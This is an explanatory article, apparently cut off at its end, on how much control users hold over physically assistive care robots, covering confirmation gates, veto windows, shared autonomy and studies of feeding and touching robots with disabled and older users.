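# User control over care robots: confirmation before movement and who holds the override

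## What does it mean to control a robot that touches you?

A care robot helps a person with daily living or nursing. Some care robots only talk, give reminders and keep people company. Others touch the people they help, for example to feed, dress or wash them, lift them out of bed or steady them as they walk. *Physically Assistive Robots* (Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak, 2023), a review of 87 studies, distinguishes these machines from "socially assistive" robots, which help through conversation and encouragement. The term "physically assistive" also covers robots that fetch and carry things.

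Many people who use these robots have paralysis, weak muscles or poor balance. They can't do the task alone, and some can't push the robot away either, so whoever controls the robot also has some control over their bodies.

### The machines, and which of them are on sale

Feeding arms are the most mature kind. The Obi, a small tabletop arm from the American company DESĪN, scoops food from a dish and carries it to a point near the mouth. Living Made Easy, a British equipment directory, lists it from £6,105 (*Obi Dining Robot*). The Neater Eater and the Mealtime Partner are competing products. *Usability and Functional Outcomes of the Obi3 Robotic Feeding Device* (Fairman, 2026) describes week-long trials of the newest Obi in ordinary settings such as homes, schools and clinics. Among 15 users with severe impairment of both arms, the average score for inability to feed themselves fell from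 3.80 to 0.60. The manufacturer ran the study and wrote the unvalidated rating scale, so the size of that drop deserves some caution, but the finding that people could operate the arm in these settings is easier to believe.

Wheelchair-mounted robot arms are also commercial products. *Breathe with Me* (2025) describes two, the JACO and the iARM, as being in daily use.

Hello Robot, a Californian company, released a mobile arm for the home, the Stretch 4, in May 2026. It has a wheeled base, a post and a telescoping arm with a gripper, and it costs $29,950. Anyone can buy one, but the company markets it to researchers and developers. In pilots, people with severe mobility impairments have controlled Stretch robots through a phone app to fetch water, close blinds and feed themselves. *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support* (O'Brien, 2026) reports on a visit to a New Hampshire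 couple with a Stretch 4. A university laboratory runs the robot, which mostly prompts the husband, who has dementia, to eat, drink and exercise.

Lifting is harder, and engineers have been trying to automate it for a long time. Japanese care workers lift patients about 40 times a day, according to 凤凰网's *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅，2030年还能换尿布，赛博养老有着落了？* (2026), a Chinese news report. The Japanese institute RIKEN had a bear-faced prototype, RIBA-II, lifting people in 2011. The state of the art is still a prototype. *Into My Arms* (Miller, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) describes how AIREC, a humanoid on wheels, carried a mannequin from a bed to a wheelchair with no human intervention. The mannequin weighed 15 kg, and the robot's joints can manage about 35 kg, which rules out nearly every adult. Simpler transfer machines are further along. 凤凰网 reports that several Chinese firms have launched them and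 that care homes are piloting similar products.

Robot arms that dress and wash people are still mostly laboratory work. Nanavati and colleagues found that many people need help with dressing and bathing, but few robotics papers address either. One Chinese company, Zuowei, advertises humanoids for dressing, bathing, toileting and feeding, but its advertising isn't evidence that they have been tested in trials.

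Walking supports described in research include motorised walkers that change their push when the user starts to lose balance. Exoskeletons, powered frames worn on the limbs, have been on sale for more than a decade, and laboratories still build experimental ones.

### Four powers inside one word

"Control" here can mean the power to start a movement, to steer it (by setting the robot's destination, speed and path), to stop it, or to overrule a command from another person or the robot's own software. Stopping and overruling are easy to confuse, but a stop ends the motion, while overruling determines whose command the robot follows next.

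In practice, a person can have some of these powers without the others. For example, a woman with paralysis in all four limbs might eat with an Obi, using one switch to choose the food and another to bring it to her. She starts each movement and sets the pace of the meal. The company told The Robot Report that anyone who can move a muscle or make a sound can operate it, for instance by sipping and puffing on a straw.

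She has little control over the arm. Someone has to teach it where her mouth is, using a button described in School Health's *Obi Robotic Feeding Device*, and in her case a carer does this. From then on the software moves the spoon. A second button turns the machine on and off, but she can't reach it. The newest model adds a "patient power-on" mode, which should give her some of that control back. Unless one of her switches also stops the arm, she can refuse a spoon that is already coming only by turning her head or calling out. The carer can overrule her by switching the machine off or, less obviously, by deciding what goes in the dish.

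*A Survey of Robotic Systems for Nursing Care* (Nieto Agraz, Pfingsthorn and colleagues, 2022) describes Yurina, a robot that lifts patients from bed and takes commands by voice or touchscreen while a caregiver works beside it. The survey calls the patient's usual role the "object of manipulation". If a nurse gives the commands, the nurse starts the lift, shares the steering with the software, and can stop the robot from the screen. The patient can say "put me down", but the robot will act on this only if the nurse agrees or the voice control responds to the patient.

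With AIREC, the nurse does not steer the robot either. Miller and colleagues trained the robot's control policy in simulation, then replayed the resulting trajectories on the real machine "open-loop", meaning that its path was fixed before it touched the mannequin and nothing it sensed during the lift could change it.

Having the diner start the robot and the nurse stop it is a design choice, not a mechanical necessity. A designer could put a stop switch in the man's hand, or let the woman teach the arm where her mouth is. *The case for an intervention scale to design the balance of authority* (Van Maris, Sumpter and colleagues, 2021) treats the division of authority between user and robot as something to design for each situation. *Helping People Through Space and Time* (Newman, Aronson and colleagues, 2022) argues that an assistive robot should be autonomous in its actions and subordinate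 in its goals. The feeding arm fits this description well. The lifting machine fits it too, even though the goal may be the nurse's rather than that of the person being lifted. The paper notes that when several people are involved, somebody has to choose which of them sets the goal.

### From teleoperation to full autonomy

Engineers usually describe control as a single range from teleoperation, in which a person directs every movement from the same room or from far away, to full autonomy, in which the robot does the task without further input. They call everything in between shared control or shared autonomy.

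Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, use a common way of putting a number on it:

output command = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × user's command

When α is 0, the person is teleoperating the arm, and when α is 1, only the software's command moves it. If a user pushes the joystick left while the software steers straight ahead toward the cup, and the two commands are equally strong, the arm moves 45 degrees away from where the user pointed at α = 0.5 and about 72 degrees away at α = 0.75.

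The formula blends control of steering but leaves out starting, stopping and speed. In the study's own system, the software could change the arm's direction, but the arm moved only while the user pushed the joystick, and the push also set the speed until the gripper got close to the object. So even at α = 1, the user could still start and stop the arm, using the joystick like an accelerator pedal. Engineers call a control that works only while someone presses or grips it a hold-to-run control. An "autonomous" arm with this kind of control gives its user far more control than an equally autonomous arm that a nurse starts from a screen.

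Control can also be classified by who does the sensing, planning and acting in a task, as Nanavati and colleagues do in their review. One drinking robot lets the user control how far the glass tilts. One grasping robot plans several ways to pick up an object, shows them to the user, and carries out the one the user chooses. A robot can also do all three parts itself but wait for the user's approval before each movement, an arrangement called a confirmation gate. The review finds no level of autonomy that is best for everybody, and it recommends building several into the same robot, partly so that a person can switch to a lower one when something goes wrong.

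### Feeling in control and being in control

Psychologists use "sense of agency" for the feeling of controlling events through one's own actions. A person has effective control if their commands actually change what the machine does. The two usually occur together. In the comparator model, a standard account of the sense of agency, people predict the result of an action and compare it with what they then perceive, and a mismatch weakens the feeling.

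But people can feel in control without having any control. In an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues, people watched themselves in a mirror while a helper behind them stretched out both arms and moved them on instruction. Participants who heard each instruction in advance reported some sense of control over the helper's hands.

Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, showed that people can feel more in control when they have less control, and can lose the feeling of control while still having all of it. Seventeen students used two keys to steer a moving dot into a square, and after each trial they rated how much they had controlled the dot. The dot responded after a delay of 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds. In half the trials, once the dot was heading roughly the right way, the computer secretly ignored key presses that would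 have turned it away from the square. With the two longer delays, students felt more in control when the computer ignored some of their commands. They also reached the square faster, and apparently took this as a sign that they were in control. In the other trials, the computer carried out every command, but students felt less in control as the delay grew.

Collier and colleagues seem to have found the opposite about assistance. Their 24 participants guided a robot arm towards a small can at five settings of α. The more the software steered, the shorter the arm's path became, and the less the participants felt that they were moving the arm. The two results probably don't conflict, because the students' helper only deleted mistakes, and did so secretly, while the robot arm visibly went somewhere other than where its user had pointed, and the participants knew that the software was assisting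 them. We can't learn much from either group about people who depend on care robots. One consisted of students and the other was mostly under 30, and Collier and colleagues warn against applying their findings directly to disabled users.

Designers can create a feeling of control separately from control itself. Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, suggest keeping operators continuously engaged with the controls even if their input does not fully affect the output. *Control Without Control* (2026) proposes assistive robots that respond to a user's natural signals, so that people may feel in control without giving explicit commands. This could help someone who finds giving constant commands exhausting. But a questionnaire showing that users feel in control is not evidence that the stop function works, so someone has to test it by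 trying to stop the robot.

### What contact changes

A warehouse worker who dislikes what a robot arm is doing can step back. Someone being fed by a robot arm can perhaps turn her head, but someone being lifted by a machine can't move away at all. Care robots often touch people who can't get away from them, so any power these people have to stop the robot must come from its design. HRI Value Compass' *Agency*, a guide to values in robot design, says that a robot should never physically constrain or force its user, which is a demanding rule for a machine whose job is to hold someone.

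A care robot that fails can injure the person it is helping. Nanavati and colleagues list choking and cuts as risks of feeding robots, and collisions and falls as risks of robots that help people move around. O'Brien notes that a humanoid that trips could fall on someone with limited mobility. Hello Robot gives a similar reason for keeping its Stretch robot light and compact.

Steering also matters more when the load is a person. Miller and colleagues compared their method with a simpler one that rewarded the simulated robot for getting a human model closer to the wheelchair, without requiring it to keep hold of the body. They trained the simpler method five times on a version of the task with an obstacle. One policy carried the model upside down by the ankles, two launched it into the air, one flipped it through a full circle, and one succeeded. The added structure in the team's own method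 fixed this problem. Still, a clear goal like "take him to the wheelchair" leaves out nearly everything the man would care about.

The team also trained a policy while applying random forces of 300 to 500 newtons to the model's chest to imitate spasms and tremors. The robot learned to hold the body tighter. That is the right response to a spasm but the wrong one to a person struggling to get free, and a force on the chest could come from either.

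Freezing also has more serious consequences when the robot is bearing the user's weight. A feeding arm that freezes leaves only a spoon in the air, but a lifting machine that freezes halfway leaves a person suspended until somebody gives the next command.

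## How does a rule that the robot must ask before moving work?

A confirmation gate stops the robot at a certain point until a person says yes. To build one, a designer has to decide several details that this description doesn't specify.

If a robot helps a man put on a shirt, its designer has to decide which movements need his permission. Picking the shirt up from a chair probably doesn't, but pulling a sleeve over his stiff elbow probably does. One approval might cover a single tug, the whole sleeve or the whole shirt. If it covers the whole shirt, he answers fewer questions but agrees to movements he can't yet picture.

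The user's permission should also expire. If he agrees, then sneezes and twists in his chair while the software is planning a path, the robot still has permission to move past his arm even though the arm has moved. Hold-to-run controls set the strictest time limit, because permission ends as soon as he lets go.

The user needs a way to answer. Designers have tried buttons, speech, an open mouth, gaze and brain signals. They also have to decide what happens if the user doesn't answer.

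### When silence means no and when it means yes

For this choice, engineers usually cite a scale from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on remotely operated machines. The scale runs from level 1, where the human does everything, to level 10, where the computer decides everything and ignores the human. In the simplified wording in Inagaki's *Adaptive Automation* (2003), the computer at level 5 suggests an action and carries it out "if the human approves". At level 6, it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution".

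Level 5 is a confirmation gate and level 6 is a veto window. A feeding arm with a confirmation gate holds the fork in front of a woman until she says yes. An arm with a veto window announces that the fork is coming, waits perhaps five seconds, and then brings it unless she objects. If she can't respond because she is coughing or her switch has slipped off the armrest, the arm with the gate stays still, while the arm with the veto window brings the fork to her face anyway.

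According to Inagaki, the human keeps final authority up to level 5, and level 6 violates the principle that a human should always have it. An alert person with a working switch can still block every movement at level 6, but her authority then depends on her being able to answer in time.

Level 6 has advantages. Some combat aircraft warn the pilot to pull up when they are about to hit the ground, and the computer takes over if the pilot doesn't react. A pilot who doesn't react to that warning probably needs help. Inagaki also describes a simulation of nuclear plant operators dealing with a ruptured steam generator tube. Of levels 5, 6 and 7, level 6 had the shortest expected completion time. Level 7, at which the computer acts first and informs the human afterwards, gave the best result for mental workload. The ranking may not carry over to care, since a diner's situation differs from a plant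 operator's, but the simulation shows that asking for approval can take both time and attention.

### Three waits in every bite

Amal Nanavati, who led the review of 87 studies, also led the development of a feeding arm at the University of Washington that relies heavily on confirmation gates. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) describes the arm in detail. Two men with quadriplegia, Tyler Schrenk and Jonathan Ko, helped to design and test it as "community researchers" and are co-authors of the paper. Schrenk died in 2023, before the home trial the team had planned with him, and Ko took over his role.

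The system uses a JACO arm, which can stand on a tripod or attach to a wheelchair or a hospital table. The arm holds a fork with a force sensor and has a camera on its wrist. The user controls it through a web app on a phone, tablet or laptop, with whatever assistive technology they already use for that device. A separate emergency stop button is within the user's reach.

A bite begins with the fork above the plate. The user taps a piece of food on the live camera image, the software outlines three candidates, and the user picks one. The arm then skewers the food and lifts it. By default, it then waits for the user at three points. An app setting called "auto-continue" can replace each wait with an automatic check.

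| Where the arm waits | What the user's yes does | What replaces the yes under auto-continue |
|---|---|---|
| In a resting position, after picking up food | Moves the fork to a point from which the camera can see the user's face | The camera detects food on the fork |
| In front of the face | Moves the fork in a straight line to the mouth | The camera detects a face at the expected distance |
| At the mouth | Moves the fork away | The camera detects an empty fork |

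The two food checks need a consistent result for three seconds. If the first check finds no food, the arm returns to the plate to try again. If the result is unclear, the arm goes back to waiting for the user. Under auto-continue, silence therefore counts as consent only when the camera data support it. This resembles a veto window without an announced countdown. The app shows a lock icon whenever the arm needs a button press to move, so users can tell whether it will move if they do nothing.

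In design sessions, the team and a community researcher went through a bite step by step. The team concluded that some users would want fewer steps, which led to auto-continue.

While the arm is moving, the user can pause it from the app, then resume the movement, retry it or send the arm back a step. They can also switch to teleoperation at any time, using buttons to shift the fork, rotate it or turn a single joint. Confirmation alone would let the user only start a movement, but these controls also let them stop and steer it.

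Other protections work without the user. The arm aborts a movement if the force on the fork passes a limit. The limit is 1 newton near the face (roughly the weight of a small apple), up to 50 newtons while the fork is stabbing food, and 4 newtons otherwise. A separate program, the watchdog, checks 60 times a second that the force sensor and the emergency stop are connected and that nobody has pressed the stop. The arm stops if it receives no all-clear message from the watchdog for 0.5 seconds. The fork could travel 6 centimetres in that time at its top speed near the mouth, 12 centimetres a second.

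### Six people, one meal each

In the first study, five people with motor impairments and Ko each ate a meal of their choice in a cafeteria, an office or a conference room. They could pause the arm and send it back but not teleoperate it, and the only wait they could make automatic was the one before the mouth.

All five participants managed to eat, taking between 14 and 31 bites, but the meals were slow. The median time per bite ranged from 1:00 to 2:26 minutes, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities. In a video, a caregiver feeding Schrenk took one to three seconds to bring each bite and had the next one ready when Schrenk finished chewing. Four of the five participants named speed as the first thing to improve.

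The gates caused only part of the delay. In the team's published breakdown for one man who ate 30 bites, most of the time went on the arm picking up food and moving to his mouth, so the robot would still have been slow without any gates.

Participants fixed 47 problems themselves through the app, and researchers stepped in 24 times, for example to move a plate, straighten the fork or restart software. One man made 22 of the 47 fixes, mostly by closing browser pop-ups, so the totals overstate how well the others could fix problems themselves. The other five participants made 25 fixes, and researchers stepped in 21 times for them. Results varied widely among these five, with one man resolving eight of his nine problems and one woman two of her twelve.

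All six reported a stronger sense of independence with the robot than with a caregiver. Three agreed more strongly for the robot that they got the next bite when they wanted it, one gave the same answer for both, and two rated the robot lower. Four were less confident of staying safe with the robot than with a caregiver, although only one of them did not agree that he had felt safe with it. These ratings come from six people and one meal each, so they give only a rough impression.

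Some of the failures are more informative about gates than the ratings are. During one man's meal, the arm made an extremely large swing on its way to the plate. He had approved the destination, but the app had not shown him the path. A researcher pressed the emergency stop and the press didn't register, so a second researcher shut down the control software. The watchdog's check on the button had evidently missed the fault. Ko later experienced a similar swing. He pressed the button himself, and the arm stopped at once.

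The team replaced the button's worn adapter and made the software reject any path with too much joint rotation. The rotation limit caused a new problem at a later meal, when the only path the software could find in time was a large swing. The arm was stuck until a researcher raised the limit and restarted the code.

In another failure, a general permission given before the meal in effect overrode a specific command given during it. A man had the fork at his mouth and pressed "back" by mistake, which moved it a short distance away. Because his auto-continue setting was still on and the camera still detected his face, the arm brought the fork straight back to him. Anyone who had pressed "back" on purpose would have got the same result. The team fixed this before the next participant's meal.

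When one woman's force sensor lost its wireless connection, the arm stopped. After the connection returned, she had to start the movement again herself. Requiring the user to restart is sensible for any care robot, since a person who agreed to a movement before a fault may no longer want it afterwards.

People also gave answers that they didn't mean. Two participants told the arm to bring them an empty fork after it had failed to pick up any food. One then paused the arm, and the other sent it back from the next screen. These slips look like the habit that forms when someone presses the same button dozens of times, though the study didn't test for that. One woman pressed the emergency stop by accident, and researchers had to restart the code before she could go on eating.

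### Ten meals at home

The second study put the robot in Ko's home for five days. He ate two meals a day with it, in bed on two of the days and in his wheelchair on the other three. This time he had every option, including teleoperation and all three auto-continue settings.

He fed himself all ten meals. An occupational therapist judged that his independence at meals had risen from "dependent" to "supervision", meaning a caregiver stands by and helps now and then. But the automatic functions were unreliable. The arm brought at least 80% of bites to his mouth by itself in only six of the ten meals, and picked up at least 80% by itself in only five.

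The software sometimes misjudged where Ko's face was, partly because of poor lighting, and he worried that the fork might come near his eyes. Continuing to approve each movement would have done little to protect him, because the robot could still be wrong about where his mouth was. He steered the fork himself, which took many separate commands until he found a resting position from which turning a single joint brought the fork directly to his mouth.

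From then on, each button press produced one movement that he had chosen and could predict. This was a better confirmation step than the one that came with the robot, and he could design it only because the team had given him control over the positions and joints.

When the arm kept missing food, he sometimes let it move above the plate, paused it and did the rest by hand. He said he would have been frustrated if it had kept trying. He called the experience "weirdly empowering", even though he expected a meal to take three times as long. A bigger problem for him was that he had to keep looking at the robot, which meant he couldn't work while eating, though he could watch television.

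Ko helped design the system, and researchers were present at every meal, so the study can't show how well a new user would manage it alone. Nanavati and colleagues say that future trials need to include other users and, eventually, run without researchers present.

There may also be a case for requiring the robot to ask before its software takes over from the user. Karim, Nanavati and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Levels of Autonomy for Personalization in Assistive Robotics*, showed simulated videos to one man with quadriplegia. In the version he liked best, the user steers the arm roughly towards the plate, and the software takes over once part of the plate is in the camera's view. He said he would use this 99% of the time, but suggested a button to tell the robot when to take control. Karim and colleagues respond that an extra click might add delay and make the robot more dependent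 on its user. Those drawbacks seem minor if the arm would otherwise start moving by itself while he still thinks he is steering.

### Answering with a full mouth

The largest differences in bite time among the six diners came from how they answered the robot. Four used a finger or a stylus, so they could send the fork away and choose the next bite while still chewing, but the other two needed their mouths to answer.

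The man with the slowest bites controlled his phone by voice. He couldn't give a command while chewing, which took him about 30 seconds a bite, or while he or anyone else at the table was talking. So the fork stayed near his face until he had swallowed and the conversation paused. Choosing food was also slow, because voice control works well for labelled buttons, but to pick a point on a picture he had to zoom in through a series of grids. His median time for this was 22 seconds, compared with about six for the people who used touch. He was also one of the two people who rated the robot below a caregiver for getting the next bite when they wanted it.

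Ko used a mouth joystick and clicked by sucking air through a straw, which could make him choke if he had food in his mouth. He could use the joystick while others were talking, which made him faster than the voice user, but he had to move his head around the fork to reach it.

In both cases, the man had to use his mouth to answer the robot just after it had filled his mouth with food. A veto window would make this worse, because a man who can object only by speaking can't do so while he chews, and a five-second window will close long before he has swallowed. Auto-continue at the mouth might have helped both men, since the robot would have withdrawn the fork once the camera detected that it was empty, but the first study didn't offer it.

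Conversation can also interfere with confirmation. Three people left the fork in front of their faces while they talked, one of them for about two minutes. One woman had forgotten that she needed to tap a button to move it. The voice user's phone also mistook a number he said in conversation for a command. This only opened a video view, but a number assigned to a different button might have moved the fork. The participant in Karim and colleagues' study worried that voice control might fail in a noisy room.

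Speech is still attractive for people who can't press anything. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) describes a test in which 11 older adults controlled an Obi through a speech interface based on a language model. This kind of interface can make commands easier to phrase, but it can't help a person speak while chewing.

An open mouth seems a more natural signal, since people open their mouths to eat anyway. *WAFFLE* (2025) compared it with bites at fixed intervals and with wearable sensors that required no deliberate signal. One participant preferred the sensors because opening the mouth took effort and fixed intervals meant needless waiting. Another felt obliged to open their mouth mid-conversation to get food. Another complaint was that the robot hadn't detected the signal.

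Gaze has a similar weakness, because people look at many things they don't want to choose. Designers usually require the user to keep looking at a target for a set time. A longer time reduces accidental selections, but it is more tiring and the system misses more real ones. Brain signals, which engineers have used to control at least one meal robot, require no movement. But the software has to infer a yes from a faint, noisy recording, so reducing accidental selections again means missing more real ones.

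A robot can avoid these problems by giving the user several ways to communicate with it. *FEAST* (2025) describes a feeding robot with accessible buttons, status lights, microphones and speakers. Users can also create their own gestures. A person could speak between bites and use a button or a nod while chewing.

No communication channel helps someone who finds the robot's questions hard to follow. *Human-Robot Commensality* (2022) points out that the feeding systems then on the market all required users to trigger each bite, which is difficult for people with cognitive disabilities. *Towards Wearable Interfaces for Robotic Caregiving* (Padmanabha, Majidi and Erickson, 2025) notes that triggering every action adds to the workload even for people who can do it easily. Its alternative is for the robot to infer readiness from signals such as chewing, so that it can ask less often.

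### Ninety answers in one meal

Suppose a woman eats 30 bites with the Washington arm and leaves all three gates on. She has to confirm 30 × 3 = 90 times. Choosing the food takes at least two more taps per bite, or 60 in total, but she would probably want to make these choices anyway.

Now suppose that the system misses 5% of her answers. This figure is an assumption, chosen to make the arithmetic concrete. She has to repeat each missed answer, and the system can miss the repeat too, so the expected number of attempts is:

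90 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 94.7

That is about five extra answers per meal. Her chance of finishing the meal without a miss is 0.95⁹⁰, or about 1%. If she takes ten seconds to notice each miss and answer again, she loses about 47 seconds. The delay is annoying, and someone who has to swallow before repeating a spoken command would lose more time, but the arm does nothing unexpected in the meantime.

A false yes, where the system registers an answer that she didn't give, is a different matter. Suppose that this happens at only 1% of the gates, a fifth of the rate of missed answers. The chance of at least one false yes in a meal is:

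1 − 0.99⁹⁰ ≈ 60%

Thirty of the 90 gates come just before the fork moves to her mouth. The chance of at least one false yes there is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. If she eats three such meals a day, the fork will approach without her permission nearly once a day on average. She might be coughing or turning to speak to someone when it does. The 1-newton limit should keep the contact gentle, but even gentle contact with a fork is dangerous to an eye.

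A designer should usually accept that the robot will miss more real yeses if that means it registers fewer false ones, for instance by requiring a longer press or a second tap. It makes sense to be strictest before the fork moves to the user's mouth. Confirming should be easier when the fork is waiting to move away, because a missed yes leaves it at the user's face. The same goes for when a lifting machine is waiting to lower someone.

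With a veto window, the woman only needs to answer when she wants to refuse. If she is happy with 27 of the 30 approaches to her mouth, she answers three times at that gate instead of 30. But a missed answer is now a missed refusal, whereas at a confirmation gate she could refuse by doing nothing. At the same 5% rate, the system would miss 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 refusals per meal, so about once every seven meals the fork would come after she had said no.

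## Do people want to be asked before each movement?

Someone who wants to be asked may find it worthwhile to answer 90 prompts in a meal. Preference studies suggest that people want a robot to ask before movements that could hurt or startle them, but that some find constant questions tiresome. The evidence is thin because most of it comes from interviews, videos or a single session with a robot, and the most thorough experiment on speech before touch tested a warning rather than a request for permission.

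### Closing drawers and full hands

For *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026) twice interviewed four adults in their 70s and 80s. The first interviews were about daily routines. For the second, they watched videos of a cabinet with motorised drawers and a cart that carries things around the house. The participants often wanted the furniture to ask before it closed a drawer or moved, mainly to avoid surprises and injuries.

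But all four wanted the cart to come without being called when both hands were full. Two liked the idea of the medicine drawer opening by itself when a dose was due. One wanted the robot to come over to serve as a seat only when asked.

People can consistently want to be asked before some movements and not others. A question is more useful when the answer might be no and a wrong guess would hurt someone, but less useful when answering is hard. A closing drawer can trap fingers, and the person using it may well want it to wait. Someone carrying two bags of shopping almost certainly wants the cart and can't easily press a button to confirm.

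Lee and colleagues had only four participants, too few to establish a general preference, and the furniture in their study doesn't handle anyone's body. The researchers had written scenarios in which the robot asks for confirmation, and they explained scenarios to the participants alongside the videos, which may have prompted some of the requests. Their table of individual answers doesn't show how many of the four wanted to be asked before a drawer closed.

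### Making decisions for a feeding robot

An older study, *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020), put a similar choice to ten people who would need the robot. They were aged 28 to 57, and most had spinal cord injuries. An earlier feeding arm at the University of Washington fed them pieces of fruit in a laboratory.

In the version with the least autonomy, the user picked a fruit and then made three more decisions: whether the fork should go in straight or at an angle, whether it should arrive level or tilted, and when it should arrive. In each of three other versions, the software made one of those three decisions. Participants also tried these three versions with a deliberate mistake added. They had already used a fully autonomous version, in which they only chose the fruit.

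The ratings showed no statistically significant difference between the levels of autonomy. Participants felt that making all the decisions took more effort than full autonomy, and handing over just one decision didn't seem to reduce that effort. They still agreed that they would use the robot every day at that level of effort. Eight more people with impairments watched videos of an actor using the robot, and their ratings didn't differ significantly either.

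These results don't show that people have no preference, since a study of ten participants could easily miss one. The team had also tuned the robot so that whatever the user chose would work, which made the version that asked the most questions look better than it otherwise would have.

The study is also weaker evidence about permission than it might seem, because every version waited for some signal from the diner before approaching the face. Even when the software decided the timing, it brought the fork only once the camera detected an open mouth.

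Individual comments are more useful than the averages. One participant, with an injury at the very top of the spinal cord, disliked going "step by step" and wanted to give a single command and leave everything but the speed to the robot. Another preferred the robot to act on its own until something went wrong, and then to ask him how to proceed. Nobody noticed when the robot waited five seconds too long after they opened their mouths. Perhaps a short wait bothers people less than having to do something to end it.

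Participants with more severe impairments rated the robot higher than the others did. They may have found it more useful, but people with few alternatives may also put up with more. One man said that using the robot, limitations and all, "totally beats going hungry". That is a good reason to build the robot, but it doesn't show that he likes being asked before each movement.

Later work suggests that preferences vary a lot from person to person. In the 2024 study *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application*, people with limited use of their arms rated how much automation they wanted, from 0 for none to 10 for a robot that does everything. The most common answer was 5, other answers were spread fairly evenly below it, and nobody chose the highest levels. Participants said they didn't want to become dependent on a device but agreed they needed some automation. Their answers differ from that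 of the diner who wanted to give one command, but a single rating doesn't show whether someone wants to steer or wants the robot to ask first.

*Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) separates these questions. It describes a way for people with paralysis to tell a kitchen robot, in their own words, how fast it should move, how close it should come and how often it should notify them. It seems right to let each person choose how often the robot notifies them, given how much the comments differ. But the robot in that study only fetches and places objects, and people may want more notice from one that touches them.

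Diners in the Washington team's later trials felt more independent with the robot than with a caregiver, but the trials didn't compare meals with and without confirmation steps.

### A warning that made people more tense

A robot could also announce what it is about to do without waiting for an answer. Chen, King and colleagues (2013) expected people to like this. In *An Investigation of Responses to Robot-Initiated Touch in a Nursing Context*, they had a robot called Cody wipe the forearms of 56 Georgia Tech students, most of them studying engineering.

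Each student lay in a hospital bed with one arm in a marked position. The students had heard that the robot would mime nursing tasks but didn't know it would deliberately touch them. Cody took about seven seconds to reach over and lower a towel-covered paddle onto the forearm. It then wiped 14 centimetres in one direction and back, pressing with about 2.4 newtons on average, and withdrew.

The wiping was the same for everyone, but Cody's speech varied in two ways, which made four groups of 14. Half the students heard it speak before the touch and half afterwards. Within each half, one group heard that the purpose was cleaning: "I am going to rub your arm. I am going to clean you." (After the touch, Cody said this in the past tense.) The other group heard a comforting message, "Everything will be all right, you are doing well", which was worded the same before and after.

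Ten of the 28 students who were told the robot's touch was for comfort agreed that they would have preferred the robot not to touch them, compared with one of the 28 who were told it was for cleaning.

Warned students responded worse than the others on nine of the 11 measures on which the researchers had predicted they would respond better. They reported more arousal, meaning they felt more keyed up. Their positive mood averaged 25.1 on a scale from 10 to 50, against 30.0 for the others. They also agreed more strongly that they would rather the robot hadn't touched them.

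Some of this could be chance. If the warning had no effect and the 11 measures were independent, the probability that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold is:

1 − 0.95¹¹ ≈ 43%

Chen and colleagues therefore also applied a stricter threshold of 0.05 ÷ 11, or about 0.0045. Only the difference in arousal passed it, with a p-value of 0.002. So there is good evidence that the warning made these students more tense, and weaker evidence that it made them like the touch less. Their average rating of how much control they felt was the same with and without a warning.

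Chen and colleagues suggest that Cody's voice startled people. It broke a long silence, and three of the warned students complained that it had made them jump. One called it "thundering". Another possible explanation is that even the students who got no spoken warning were effectively warned, because everyone could see the arm coming for several seconds.

Skin conductance, which rises when people sweat, supports the second explanation. In usable recordings from 40 students, the robot's first action caused a clear rise, whether it spoke or reached first. A reach that came after speech caused no significant further rise. The students evidently treated a slow, visible reach as a warning.

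The recordings give less support to the theory about the voice. The first rise in skin conductance was about the same size for speech as for movement. The researchers rescaled each student's readings from 0 to 1, so the data can't show whether warned students were more aroused overall. The touch raised skin conductance by a similar amount in both groups, so the warning didn't reduce the response to contact.

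The wording may have mattered too. Half of the "warned" students heard a comforting message that never mentioned touch, so it didn't tell them what was coming. The other half heard an otherwise silent robot say that it was going to rub them. A calmer voice and a more natural sentence might have produced a different result.

When Chen and colleagues asked the students how to make the interaction more comfortable, 15 suggested a warning. They included 11 of the 28 students who hadn't had one, or about two in five, even though the warning seemed to have made the other students more tense.

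Cody gave warnings but didn't ask for permission or wait for an answer, and an experimenter had the stop button. All 56 students let the robot wipe their arms a second time, but refusing would have meant backing out of an experiment in front of two researchers. The result is a reason to design announcements carefully, but it isn't evidence against confirmation gates, because no student had the chance to say no to the robot and see it obey.

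### When speech helps

A later Japanese study, *Gaze-Height and Speech-Timing Effects on Feeling Robot-Initiated Touches* (Shiomi, Hirano and colleagues, 2020), got the opposite result on timing. Participants preferred a robot that spoke before touching them to one that spoke afterwards. Together, the two experiments suggest that the effect of a warning depends on how the robot delivers it.

One experiment shows a way to make a robot's voice less surprising. In *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a Stretch robot scratched, fed and wiped 18 people aged 74 to 90. The participants could tell it to move up the arm, go faster or press harder. Each time they spoke, it paused, usually for a second or two. One version then told the person what it would change, or asked a question if the command was unclear. A second version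 made the change silently, and a third ignored the command.

All 18 participants preferred the version of the robot that talked back. They all welcomed its questions, which it asked after 17% of the things people said to it. Opinions differed about its announcements. One participant liked being "prepared for what's going to happen", another said it didn't matter, and a third found them reassuring at first but thought they could become "annoying" over time.

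The robot in this experiment spoke only after the person had spoken to it, whereas Cody spoke without being spoken to. It also asked what people meant, and they might reasonably want to know it had understood. At a confirmation gate, a robot instead asks people to approve something it already plans to do. People didn't feel significantly more in control with the talking version than with the silent one that obeyed them.

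Participants were also poor judges of whether the robot had obeyed. When it ignored their commands about pressure while wiping their arms, they still tended to rate the task a success, and their ratings didn't differ significantly from those for the version that followed commands. Some said they had felt the pressure change.

### Leaving the first move to the person

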